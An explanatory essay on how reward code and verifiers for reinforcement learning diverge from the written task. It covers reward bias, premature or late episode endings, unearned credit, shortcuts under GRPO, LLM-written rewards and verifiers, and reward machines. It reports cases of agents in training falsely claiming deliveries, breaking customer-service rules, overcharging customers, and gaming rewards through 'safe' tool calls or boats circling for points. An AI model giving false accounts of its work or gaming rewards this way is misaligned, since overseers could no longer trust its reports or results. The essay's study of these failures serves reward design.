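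The opposite fault is a bonus for each step survived, which a programmer might add to discourage breakage. At 0.05 per step, delivery on step 30 returns 2.5. Standing still for 50 steps without touching the parcel also returns 2.5, and holding the parcel in front of the closed gate returns 2.7. The plan with the highest return, 3.5, is to wait beside the bay and deliver on step 50. Pardo and colleagues saw a similar effect in a hopping robot that received a bonus for staying upright. Without a clock or discounting, the robot learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

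*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. The agent takes any action certain to end its existence immediately if all rewards are negative, and avoids such actions if none are. Subtracting a constant from every reward can switch its behaviour, because the value of death stays at zero.

Practical evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that some common reward formulas produce only positive values and others only negative ones, while the end of an episode implicitly counts as zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested the consequences in several small simulated worlds. With positive rewards, the agents always ran to the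 time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a world where episodes could end in other ways, they led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards that could be either positive or negative.

So a bias of this kind can look like skill when it happens to suit the task. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple three-state test for learning algorithms. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the second version and badly in the first, so running both reveals the bias.

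### Endings that come too late or too soon

An environment can score a failure correctly and still not recognise that it is final. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOpt*, describe a system in which AI agents build, review and revise training environments. In one of its tasks, the agent must read and sort a file, then publish exactly one post with the requested contents. A wrong post makes success impossible, since a second post would break the requirement of exactly one. Yet in the first version of the environment, the simulated user could keep asking the agent to try again unless its reply contained one of a few refusal words. The fault and its repair come down to the condition for stopping an unsuccessful attempt:

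```
if reply.contains(refusal_words):  end_episode()    # faulty
if state.new_post_exists:          end_episode()    # repaired
```

The repair does not change the success check. To test it, the reviewers' script published a post with the wrong text and then replied "It is done." The episode ended normally with a reward of 0.

A check of the final score would not have found this fault, because the wrong post earned 0 in both versions, but the fault can still affect training. The simulated user asks for a second post that the task forbids, and the agent spends the rest of the episode on an attempt that can't succeed. If the exchange lasts until the turn limit and the training code masks cut-off runs, the wrong post contributes nothing to the update. The repair depends on the post being irreversible. If the agent could delete it and publish a correct one, stopping at the first mistake would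 remove a chance to practise recovery.

A conversation can also end before the agent has carried out its mistake. In *τ-bench*, a customer service benchmark, a language model plays the customer and ends the conversation with a stop marker. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a run in which the customer asked for a plane ticket cancellation that the airline's rules did not allow. The agent promised to cancel the ticket anyway and to issue a $100 certificate. The customer agreed and put the stop marker in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to act. The booking remained unchanged, as it should have, and the run got full reward.

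### What the final state leaves out

The reward in that case came from comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) chose this method for *τ-bench* because many different conversations can lead to the same correct result. They wrote each task so that the rules and the customer's wishes allow only one final database, which let a simple comparison replace subjective judgement. The check is also hard to fool, because an agent that only claims to have changed a booking leaves the database as it was.

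But the agent can make a false claim and then complete the task. Huang and colleagues give an example from an environment that a general coding agent built without their method. The agent in training had to deliver audio clips through an authorised route and report the delivery status accurately. In two runs, it tried to send the clips to a download tray without permission, and the tool rejected the request. It apologised in one run and falsely said it had delivered the clips in the other. In both runs, it later obtained permission, made the approved delivery and earned full reward. The verifier checked the selection of clips, the delivery receipt and the state of the catalogue, but not the record of the interaction.

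If other attempts in the same GRPO group had failed, training would have reinforced the false report as strongly as the truthful one. In the recorded groups, every attempt earned full reward, so training reinforced neither.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent can process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the rules require. To measure how often successful *τ-bench* runs break the rules, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read transcripts of such runs by three models. It found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the model and the type of task. Cao and colleagues then reviewed all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% of the verdicts. The violations range from misstated rules to real harm. In one run, the agent told a customer that an upgrade would cost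 $69, obtained consent and then charged $209, although the final database was correct.

Some side effects do show up in the final state if the verifier checks enough of it. Another *EnvOpt* task requires the agent to archive certain files before deleting them and to leave everything else alone. The first verifier checked for the requested archives but missed an extra one that the task forbade. Comparing the complete final file system with the expected one caught it. The order of events is harder to recover from the final state. An agent could read a file, delete it and then create the archive from what it had read. This would leave the same files behind but put the data at risk in between, so the repaired verifier also checks the action history.

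AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators*, an overview for developers, recommends choosing evidence separately for each requirement. The database can show that a reservation exists, while the ordered log can show whether the customer confirmed it first. The environment records the tool calls, so they are about as hard to fake as the final state. Honesty is harder to check because the agent writes its own messages, and code has to recognise a claim in free text before comparing it with the log. In *τ-bench*, the check on messages only searches for required strings, such as a refund amount.

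Reading the history also gives a verifier more ways to reject correct work. In a third *EnvOpt* task, the agent had to resolve an ambiguous request before cancelling a booking. The first verifier checked the outcome, so it could reward an agent that guessed the right booking. The revised verifier required the agent to ask for clarification first, but it recognised this only if the message contained a question mark, so an agent that wrote "Please tell me which booking you mean." would have failed. The next revision dropped the punctuation rule and kept the requirement to clarify.

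## How can reward be paid before the task is done?

The first verifier for the ambiguous booking would have rewarded an agent that guessed correctly, even if it skipped a step that the task required. Reward code can also give reward for a condition that already held when the episode began, or for a sign of progress that the agent can produce without getting closer to the goal. Each of these faults needs a different fix.

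### Credit for the starting state

Huang and colleagues found unearned credit in an environment that a general coding agent had built without their method. The agent in training had to issue a permit based on a valid qualification record and then verify access. The environment loaded an attestation at reset, and the verifier gave 0.2 if an attestation was present, so an agent that made no tool calls scored 0.2 even though no permit existed.

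If all eight attempts in a GRPO group leave the state untouched, they all score 0.2. The model learns nothing from them, just as it would if they all scored zero, but the average reward in the training log is 0.2 even though there has been no progress. A worse problem arises if a failed attempt can destroy the condition that earned the credit, because the model can then score higher by doing nothing than by trying and failing.

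In the parcel task, the correct scoring function gives 0.5 whenever the gate is open, which works as long as the gate starts closed and only the agent can open it. If a new level starts with the gate open, the code gives the agent 0.5 for standing still, even though the task statement awards it for opening the gate. From the first step, attempting delivery raises the agent's expected reward only if its chance of success is above 50%, the same threshold that applied at the gate in the original level.

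Subtracting the starting score looks like the obvious repair. *CrossEnv* does this in its reward formula:

R = 0.85(P_T − P₀) − 0.20(V_T − V₀) − 0.01n + 0.10F + 0.05FDe

P is the weighted share of task checks that pass, and V is the weighted share of standing constraints that the state violates. The subscripts 0 and T mark the start and end of the run, and n is the number of invalid actions. F is 1 if every check passes and the final answer is valid, D is 1 if the agent followed the protocol for discovering its tools, and e rises from 0 to 1 as the run gets shorter.

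The table applies the subtraction to the open-gate level and compares it with a rule that credits only a gate the agent opened.

| Rule | Idle | Hold the parcel safely | Break it | Deliver it | Try if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for an open gate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| The same, minus the starting score | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Credit only for a gate the agent opened | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

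Subtracting 0.5 from every outcome doesn't change the threshold. Under the last rule, an attempt beats idling if it has any chance of success. The remaining 20% comes from the option of holding the parcel, which earns 0.2 under the statement itself.

Under GRPO, the subtraction has no effect, because the eight attempts at a *CrossEnv* task share one starting state and all lose the same amount. In the open-gate level, a group of four might contain three idle attempts and one that breaks the parcel. With or without the subtraction, each idle attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and the one that breaks the parcel has −1.73, so the model learns not to attempt the delivery. If the code gives credit only for a gate the agent opened, all four attempts score 0 and the group has no effect.

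*CrossEnv*'s completion bonus helps a little more. If half the checks pass at the start and a failed attempt undoes them, idling is worth 0, failure −0.425 and success at least 0.525. The agent should try if its chance of success exceeds about 45%. Without subtracting the starting score, the values would be 0.425, 0 and 0.95, and the threshold would be the same.

Subtraction can even hide the fault. An idle run is a natural test for unearned credit, but after the subtraction it scores 0 whatever the checks reward.

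The agent must also be unable to lower the score that is subtracted. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), a model acts, sees the result and then makes a correction. If the first action were rewarded only for the later improvement, a worse first action would get a larger reward for the same final score. The method therefore rewards the first action for the whole final score, and uses the improvement only to reward the correction. This problem can't arise in *CrossEnv*, because the agent can't influence the starting state.

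Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, provide a general form of the rule that credits only a gate the agent opened. Their code compares the final state with the initial one and lists every field that changed. A required field counts only if the run changed it and gave it the right value. If the task requires N changes, the agent makes M of them correctly, and U is a weighted count of changes the task did not call for, the score is:

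M / (N + U)

Suppose a task requires two changes, and the agent makes one of them but also adds an unrelated record with two fields. It gets 1/(2 + 2) = 0.25, while an idle agent gets 0. Comparing the start state with the end state also blocks a loophole in simpler versions of the rule. If the code only recorded whether the agent had ever opened the gate, an agent that could also close it might shut and reopen it for the credit, even though the start and end states are the same.

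The training reward gives this score a weight of 0.9 and correct formatting a weight of 0.1, so an agent can still get a small reward without doing the task. An agent that makes one valid lookup, changes nothing and ends with the words "Task Completed" can get the full 0.1 for formatting.

*CrossEnv* also has a simpler safeguard against rewarding the agent for the starting state. When it generates a task, it doesn't insert any of the records that the agent is supposed to create. The same precaution would have prevented the fault in the open-gate level, where the generator had already completed part of the agent's task.

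### Results without the required steps

Comparing states can't detect a skipped step that leaves no trace. In one *StateForge* task, the agent must audit a hotel's records, which includes removing a verified amenity from the hotel's list and then restoring it. An agent that skips both steps leaves the same list as one that does them. Unless the environment's state includes a log of the removal, both agents get the same credit for this part of the task. Fei and colleagues leave constraints on intermediate behaviour to future work.

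The booking task has the same weakness, and it matters more there. With two candidate bookings, an agent that picks one at random will be right half the time. A lucky guess then gets the same advantage as a run in which the agent asked first.

Still, training would probably favour asking if it reliably led to success, since asking would earn about 1.0 on average and guessing 0.5. The fault becomes serious when guessing is reliable. For example, if the task generator always made the newest booking the right one, a model could learn to pick that booking without asking.

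Sometimes the environment removes the need for a required step. Huang and colleagues describe a task about scheduling a courier pickup, in which the simulated user was meant to keep the date and time private until the agent had sent a message, but the code revealed them before the agent had written anything. Even with a verifier that read the whole conversation, the agent could not have learned to ask for the date and time, because it already had them.

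An agent can also perform required steps in the wrong order without the result showing it, as with the files that had to be archived before deletion. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains educational agents, gives the example of an agent that saves a well-written study plan before asking for the learner's goals and daily budget.

Science questions are a less clear case. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it. It conjectures that reinforcement learning encourages this habit, but does not test this in a training experiment. If only the final answer counts, guessing and verifying earns more reward than giving up, and a derived answer earns no more than one found by search. Whether this reward mismatches the task depends on the task statement. If the statement asks only for a number, searching for the number is legitimate.

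Reward code that checks for particular steps can easily require too many. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer queries that needed up to six dependent tool calls. A reward that compared the model's calls with a reference solution penalised valid alternatives, and the trained model solved none of the test queries that needed five or six calls. With their own reward, which ignores the reference calls, the model solved 90% of those queries. So the code should check a step only if the task statement requires it, not merely because the reference solution includes it.

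### Signs of progress that come without the goal

When an agent enters the loading bay with the parcel, delivery is usually one action away. A programmer may treat the two as the same:

```
if state.parcel_held and state.agent_in_bay:  return 1.0    # faulty: not put down yet
if state.parcel_delivered:                    return 1.0    # correct
```

The faulty line ends the episode one action early, so the agent never practises putting the parcel down. It can earn perfect scores throughout training but fail to put the parcel down when it reaches the bay in a real warehouse.

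The best-known example of such a reward is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect progress towards finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Rewarding each target only once would have stopped the circling, but an agent could still have collected the targets without finishing. The researchers had assumed the aim of finishing and not written it as a rule, so this is more an example of a badly chosen goal than of a mismatch between the stated task and the code.

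Kulkarni and colleagues saw a similar effect in a language model. Their full reward is out of 10 points, which they rescale to a maximum of 1. The model gets 1 point for a valid format, up to 3 for matching the tools' definitions, 1 if every call runs without error, and 5 for the right answer. In one experiment, they compared versions that left out some of these parts.

With credit only for format and the right answer, the model answered 66.15% of test queries correctly. Adding credit for tool calls that run lowered this to 63.58%. Accuracy on single-call queries fell from 94.38% to 87.29%, though accuracy on two-call queries rose from 1.25% to 12.63%. According to the training logs, the model had learned to send most queries to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, even though its answers were wrong.

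With all four parts, accuracy reached 98.57%. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that the checks against the tools' definitions draw a distinction that the other parts don't. But a wrong answer that calls a safe tool can also pass these checks, and it then earns 5 of the 10 points. The checks probably help by rewarding near misses. A call to the right tool with one wrong parameter earns 3.75 points, and the model can earn more by correcting the parameter. Without the checks, such a call earns no more than a completely wrong one in the right format.

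### Why the shortcut is learned first

A model can only learn from outcomes that occur in its attempts. Suppose it completes a task in 1% of attempts and takes a shortcut in 30%. If attempts are sampled in groups of eight, only about 8% of groups include a completed task, while about 94% include attempts both with and without the shortcut. Nearly every update therefore reinforces the shortcut, and few reinforce completing the task.

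*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes the same bias in terms of variance. When a reward is the sum of several components, GRPO's advantage gives the most weight to those that vary most. A component worth w that the agent obtains with probability q has a variance of w²q(1 − q). If the shortcut in the example is worth 0.5 and success adds 1, the shortcut has a variance of 0.0525 and success has a variance of 0.0099. The shortcut's variance is about five times as large, although it is worth half as much.

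Making the shortcut worth less helps surprisingly little. Suppose that k attempts in a group of G earn the shortcut's reward w and the rest earn nothing. The advantage of those k attempts is:

w(1 − k/G) / (w√[(k/G)(1 − k/G)]) = √[(G − k)/k]

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so the shortcut's reward, w, cancels when nothing else in the group varies. If two of eight attempts hit the shortcut, each of the two has an advantage of 1.73 whether w is 0.5 or 0.05. The size of w matters only when something else varies too, such as when some attempts succeed.

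Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, observed this order of learning in mathematics training. They gave one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first. This happened under GRPO and their own method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. With a larger model, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to the share of overlong answers, but reducing it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

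They got better results when they gave the length point only for correct answers. Correctness then fell only slightly early in training. On the AIME mathematics competition, this change raised the larger model's accuracy after training from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with their method. The model had scored 55.4% before training, so the unconditional length reward had made it worse at these problems. But the change also raised the share of overlong answers, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with their method.

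### Can training do without partial credit?

Rewarding only completed tasks would avoid these shortcuts, but a model that never completes a task would then learn nothing. In *TIER*, a model rewarded only for format and the right answer rarely solved queries that needed two or three calls and never solved longer ones. The full reward, which also gave generous credit for wrong answers, kept accuracy at 90% or more throughout, so partial credit was worth its risks here.

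How much a model needs reward before the task is done depends on how often it already succeeds. The untrained model solved none of the two-call queries, so almost all the attempts in each group would have failed. It solved 72% with three worked examples in the prompt. Training with those examples and a reward for only the right answer might have worked, but Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test that combination.

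Where partial credit is necessary, a designer can cap the score of an incomplete run. *Anchor* (2026), which covers business-planning tasks, gives at most 25 of 100 points until the agent satisfies every constraint, and none if it triggers certain serious failures. The other 75 points reward the quality of the plan and good housekeeping. If half the constraints already hold at the start, an agent that does nothing gets 12.5 points. Provided that success earns full marks, an attempt that could lose all of those points still has a higher expected score than idling if its chance of success is above 12.5%. However, GRPO rescales the small score differences within a group where no run fully succeeds, so the cap doesn't slow the learning of shortcuts in those groups.

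It seems better to combine such a cap with credit for progress that the agent itself made. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) rewards web agents for net progress on conditions that code checks in the site's records, such as creating the right entry, and not for progress the agent merely reports. *StateForge* credits only correct changes. In its experiments, reinforcement learning with this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 85.33% to 91.17% on τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, but only from 27.00% to 27.25% on a test of multi-turn tool use. *StateForge* does not compare this reward with an all-or-nothing one, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from partial credit.

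## What is lost when a written task is turned into reward code?

A reader could find most of the faults described so far by comparing the code with the task statement. That method fails where the statement leaves a choice open and the programmer has to make it. The parcel statement contains this sentence:

> If you drop the parcel, it breaks, the attempt ends at once and you score 0.

A person could follow the task statement without asking anything, but anyone turning it into code has to settle at least five questions. The first is how high the parcel must be for letting go to count as dropping it. The second is whether the agent keeps the 1.0 if it delivers the parcel, picks it up again and then drops it, since the statement doesn't specify that delivery ends the attempt. The third is whether dropping is the only failure, or whether crushing the parcel in the gate also scores 0. The fourth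 is whether side effects, such as knocking another parcel off a shelf, change the score. The fifth is whether setting the parcel gently on the floor counts as dropping it. Most people would say it doesn't, which is probably why nobody writes that rule down.

Here are two ways to code the sentence together with the rule for delivery:

```
# Coding A: the place decides
if state.just_let_go and state.parcel_in_bay:        return 1.0
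if state.just_let_go and not state.parcel_in_bay:    return 0.0

# Coding B: the height decides
if state.just_let_go and state.parcel_height > 0.1:  return 0.0    # metres
if state.just_let_go and state.parcel_in_bay:        return 1.0
```

The simulated warehouse in the earlier examples follows coding A, but that rule is part of the simulation and is not in the task statement. The table shows how a GRPO group of four attempts would fare under each coding.

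| What the agent did | Coding A | Advantage | Coding B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the parcel fall from shoulder height into the bay | 1.0 | +1.70 | 0.0 | −0.86 |
| Opened the gate, then set the parcel gently on the floor | 0.0 | −0.73 | 0.5 | +1.59 |
| Held the parcel for all 50 steps in front of the closed gate | 0.2 | −0.24 | 0.2 | +0.12 |
| Never touched the parcel | 0.0 | −0.73 | 0.0 | −0.86 |

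Coding B gives a score of 0 to the attempt that coding A reinforces most. The statement supports both readings, so this is an ambiguity rather than a mismatch, but the training algorithm treats the two cases the same way. The finished code also doesn't show that its author chose between two readings. One more sentence in the statement, such as "letting go of the parcel anywhere outside the bay counts as dropping it", would have removed the ambiguity.

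### Reward code written by language models

Researchers began using language models to write reward code for simulated robots in 2023. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a short goal and a description of the environment as Python classes. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained with the generated code did about as well as, or better than, agents trained with experts' code. Running the code and returning the error messages to GPT-4 cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 16 candidate reward functions at a time, trained an agent with each, and asked GPT-4 to improve the best one using its training statistics. The resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

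These results show less about translation than they seem to. *Eureka* chose among candidate rewards using a fitness function that people had already written, which on 20 of the 29 tasks was a test of success. GPT-4 therefore wrote the guidance towards a goal that human code already defined. Xie and colleagues had no such function and relied on a person to resolve ambiguities. For example, their instruction for a four-legged robot to lie down didn't specify which way up. The user watched a video of the trained robot and specified the orientation, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward.

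In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model infers reward code from expert demonstrations instead of a written task. On a simulated four-legged robot, code inferred by two different language models led to average returns of 5,707 and 6,085, compared with 6,239 for training on the true reward. But demonstrations are ambiguous too, because they don't show which parts of the expert's behaviour the task required.

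### Programs that run but reward the wrong thing

Code that runs but doesn't match the written task is a harder problem than code that fails to run, because it produces no error message. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models build whole training environments for simulated robots from written descriptions in *LLMs as MDP Designers*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical form of such an environment. They recorded separately whether the generated code ran and whether the robot trained in it could do the task. The table compares two general coding agents with their own system, ARPG, over ten runs per task.

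| Task | Claude Code: code ran | Robot succeeded | Codex: code ran | Robot succeeded | ARPG: code ran | Robot succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot walks | 9 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Humanoid walks | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Arm reaches a position | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Arm lifts an object | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Claude Code almost always produced a working program, but on three of the four tasks no robot learned the behavior described. Je-Gal and colleagues inspected some of the failed designs and found several kinds of inconsistency.

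One concerned the meaning of "forward". The four-legged robot was supposed to walk in a fixed direction in the world. Some designs recorded its velocity relative to its own body but wrote the reward in terms of world directions, without specifying the conversion between the two. A program can then easily confuse them:

```
reward = max(velocity_relative_to_body.x, 0)    # faulty: wherever the robot faces
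reward = max(velocity_in_world.x, 0)            # correct: the required direction
```

If the robot has turned by an angle θ and walks straight ahead at speed v, its progress in the required direction is v cos θ, but the faulty line rewards v. At 60 degrees, that is twice the real progress. After a half turn, the robot earns the full reward for walking in the opposite direction. A test in which the robot walks straight from the start would not reveal the fault, because both lines give the same value when θ is zero. The inspected design also rewarded facing the right way, which would reduce the effect of the fault but leave the velocity term wrong.

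Other faults came from thresholds. One humanoid design ended the attempt if any part except the feet touched something with a force above 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag. A robot that stumbled and steadied itself with a hand could count as having fallen. For the lifting task, some designs ended the attempt when the object's height fell below a fixed value, such as 0.25 metres, without defining where height was measured from. If it was measured from the table top, an object resting on the table would already count as dropped.

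Some designs gave no reward for lifting until a separate test detected a grasp. If the test is accurate, this only slows learning, because the robot gets little guidance before its first proper grip. The reward diverges from the stated task when the test misses a firm but unusual grip, because the robot then earns nothing for lifting the object.

ARPG produces the objective first, then the variables, the constraints and finally the reward, and it can send a doubtful step back for correction before moving on. When Je-Gal and colleagues had it produce these parts in parallel, the code for reaching and lifting still executed in at least nine of ten runs, but no robot succeeded at either task. In an audit of 420 checklist items before and after correction, ARPG repaired 130 faults, left 74 in place and introduced 30 new ones.

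A longer task description doesn't necessarily help. Codex produced a correct design for the humanoid task in seven of ten runs with a shortened description, compared with one of ten with the detailed version. Je-Gal and colleagues suggest that the short text let Codex fall back on general knowledge about walking. In ARPG, most corrections for the short description concerned the objective (what counts as success) and the variables (what to measure). The correctness figures depend on the judgement of one researcher, who didn't know which system had produced each design. The robots' success rates don't depend on that judgement, but they do depend on how well training went. The coding agents used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may make fewer of these errors.

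### Verifiers written from the task alone

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested translation more directly, for agents that use software tools. The researchers gave a coding agent a task statement and the starting state of the environment, and asked it to write a verifier without seeing a reference solution, the official tests or any attempts at the task. The finished verifier then judged attempts such as the reference solution, an empty run and a solution with a piece missing. The researchers removed tasks and attempts on which the official verdict looked unreliable, then compared the remaining verdicts with those of the benchmark's official verifier.

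They ran one model, GLM-5.2, in seven general-purpose harnesses. A harness is the software that lets a model read files, run commands and keep track of its work, and Claude Code and Codex CLI are examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance, given how often each verifier passes an attempt. If a third of the attempts are correct, a verifier that rejects everything matches the official verdict on two thirds of all attempts, but p_e is also two thirds, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. The figures below count a missing verdict as a wrong one. The last column is for *Veritas*, a version of the OpenCode harness with three additions.

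| Benchmark | Weakest plain harness | Strongest plain harness | *Veritas* |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | −0.04 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | −0.20 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Agreement varies widely between plain harnesses, even though the same model wrote every verifier. On Terminal-Bench, much of this variation comes from verifiers that were missing or didn't run. The pi harness had the best agreement of all on attempts that received a verdict, 0.67, but 67 of its 189 attempts received none, which reduced its overall agreement to 0.05.

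When the verifiers did run, they erred mainly by rejecting correct work, whereas the official verifiers more often accept wrong work. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers from *Veritas* rejected 97% of empty runs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In GRPO training, a verifier that rejects every attempt gives the model no training signal, but one that accepts only some correct attempts could do more harm, because it would train the model to produce whatever form the verifier accepts.

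*Veritas* tries to prevent these errors with an evidence header, a library of rules and a set of authoring principles. The evidence header lists what the verifier will receive, such as the messages and the database before and after the run. It instructs the agent writing the verifier to rely on the database wherever it can show whether a requirement was met. If no evidence can show this, the agent should leave the requirement unchecked and not invent a substitute. In one banking task, Zhang and colleagues deleted the step in which the agent being tested recorded a customer's identity check. The verifier written by plain OpenCode still accepted the run because the customer had mentioned a date of birth in the conversation. The *Veritas* verifier looked for the database record and rejected the run.

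The rule library addresses requirements that the task leaves unstated. It holds 19,603 entries on finance, law, airlines and banking, and the agent looks up those that apply. In an airline task, a customer with silver membership booked the cheapest type of ticket and asked to use all her free baggage allowance. The airline's policy allowed her one bag, but the agent writing the verifier could not see the policy. Without the *Veritas* additions, Claude Code searched the database, found no bags on any ticket of that type and concluded that the allowance was zero, so its verifier rejected the correct booking. With the additions, it found a rule that silver members get two bags on the next class of ticket up, and guessed that the cheapest class allows one fewer. The guess was right, but the rule only made it more plausible. The airline rules come from other tasks in the same benchmark, so the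 library probably helps less in domains without similar tasks to draw on.

The authoring principles are nine short instructions that tell the agent to check results and not the method, to reject an attempt that does nothing, and to use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong. They mattered more than the evidence header or the library. On τ²-bench, plain OpenCode scored 0.56 and *Veritas* 0.79. Removing the evidence header from *Veritas* lowered its score to 0.73, removing the library lowered it to 0.47, and removing the principles lowered it to 0.25. With the extra information but not the principles, the agent did worse than with no help, because it wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts.

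This restraint can make a verifier too lenient, as it did in a protein task. The agent had to find which positions in six proteins carried an unnamed feature, and only one answer was correct. Qwen3.7-Plus in a plain harness worked out its own answer, got it wrong and wrote a verifier that rejected the reference solution. The *Veritas* verifier checked only the format and whether each position held the right type of amino acid. It accepted the reference solution, but it would also accept many wrong answers that pass both checks. None of the attempts in the test was such an answer, so the measured agreement doesn't reflect this weakness.

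The evidence that these additions help OpenCode is fairly good, but *Veritas* is not clearly better than the best plain harness. Its lead is 0.03 to 0.08, and two runs of the same setup on τ²-bench differed by up to 0.08. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GLM-5.2, plain Codex CLI did better than *Veritas* on all three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

### Rules that need memory

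Some rules are hard to translate because the reward code doesn't receive the information they refer to. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, studied a simulated household robot that carries apples and eggs to a sink. The robot also had to follow two rules, which were to alternate between apples and eggs and to stay away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. The language model GPT-4o wrote reward code in two forms. The "flat" form received only the current state and action. The hierarchical form also received the robot's current subtask and, for the rule about alternating, the previous one.

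The current state doesn't show which item the robot delivered last, and GPT-4o's flat code often referred to variables that didn't exist, so it failed the validity check. Other flat programs ran but used the robot's location as a proxy for the last item, or misidentified the item it was picking up. In all three of the study's simulated worlds, flat rewards were more likely than hierarchical ones to stop the agent from completing its task. Among the household robots that completed it, 87.5% of those trained with hierarchical rewards followed the alternation rule perfectly, while none of those trained with flat rewards did.

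The stool rule applied to the whole trip, but the flat code penalized the robot only at the moment it picked up or put down an egg. Robots trained with this code scored −35.2 on the stool rule, worse than the −23.4 of robots whose reward left out the stool. Robots trained with hierarchical rewards scored −3.8.

A rule can be lost even when the state contains the information needed to express it. In a cooking task, the vegetables had to be chopped in a certain order. Flat code could have expressed this rule, but only one flat program did so correctly. Of the agents that completed the task, 10% followed the rule perfectly with flat rewards and 93% with hierarchical ones. A newer model than GPT-4o might write correct flat code for this task, but no model can write code that computes the last delivered item from a state that doesn't contain it.

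The same limit affects the rule "archive before deleting". As in the earlier file task, the final state is the same if the agent deletes the file first and writes the archive afterwards. A reward computed after every action could catch this, because for a moment neither the file nor the archive exists. That works only if some state shows the violation. If the rule is to ask the customer before cancelling a booking, and the state contains only the bookings, no state shows whether the agent asked.

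A reward that depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, is called Markov. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

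A small invented example shows how this can happen. An agent crosses two rooms and turns left or right in each, and the task is to turn the same way both times. Let x be the extra reward for turning right instead of left in the first room, and y the same for the second room. The four possible routes then earn:

| First turn | Second turn | Allowed? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | 0 |
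| Right | Right | Yes | x + y |
| Right | Left | No | x |
| Left | Right | No | y |

The value of y must be negative for left–left to beat left–right, but positive for right–right to beat right–left. No choice of x and y satisfies both conditions, even though the rule takes only one short sentence to state.

Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward for tasks of these three types or establish that none exists. Their theorem shows only that some tasks have no such reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks in three other classes.

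The theorem is less of an obstacle in practice because the designer can change what counts as the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points to later work by Abel and colleagues that resolves one of their counterexamples by constructing a richer state. In the two-room example, adding the first turn to the state is enough. The correct code for the parcel task already has some memory, since its variable `score` records the furthest stage reached so far. Verifiers for language-model agents can often read the entire rollout. The programmer still has to notice when a rule needs memory, and the environment has to record the relevant events.

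### Reward machines

A reward machine, a compromise between prose and ordinary code, makes this memory explicit. It consists of a finite set of machine states, a list of yes-or-no facts called propositions, and rules for moving between the states. If the machine is in state u and the set of true propositions is L, it moves to u′ = δ_u(u, L) and outputs the reward δ_r(u, u′). The machine's state summarises the part of the history that affects the reward, so the reward is Markov again once that state is added to the environment's state.

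For "archive before deleting", a machine could look like this:

| Machine state | Archive exists, file exists | No archive, file gone | Archive exists, file gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to Archived | Go to Failed, reward 0 | ? |
| Archived | Stay | Go to Failed, reward 0 | Go to Done, reward 1 |

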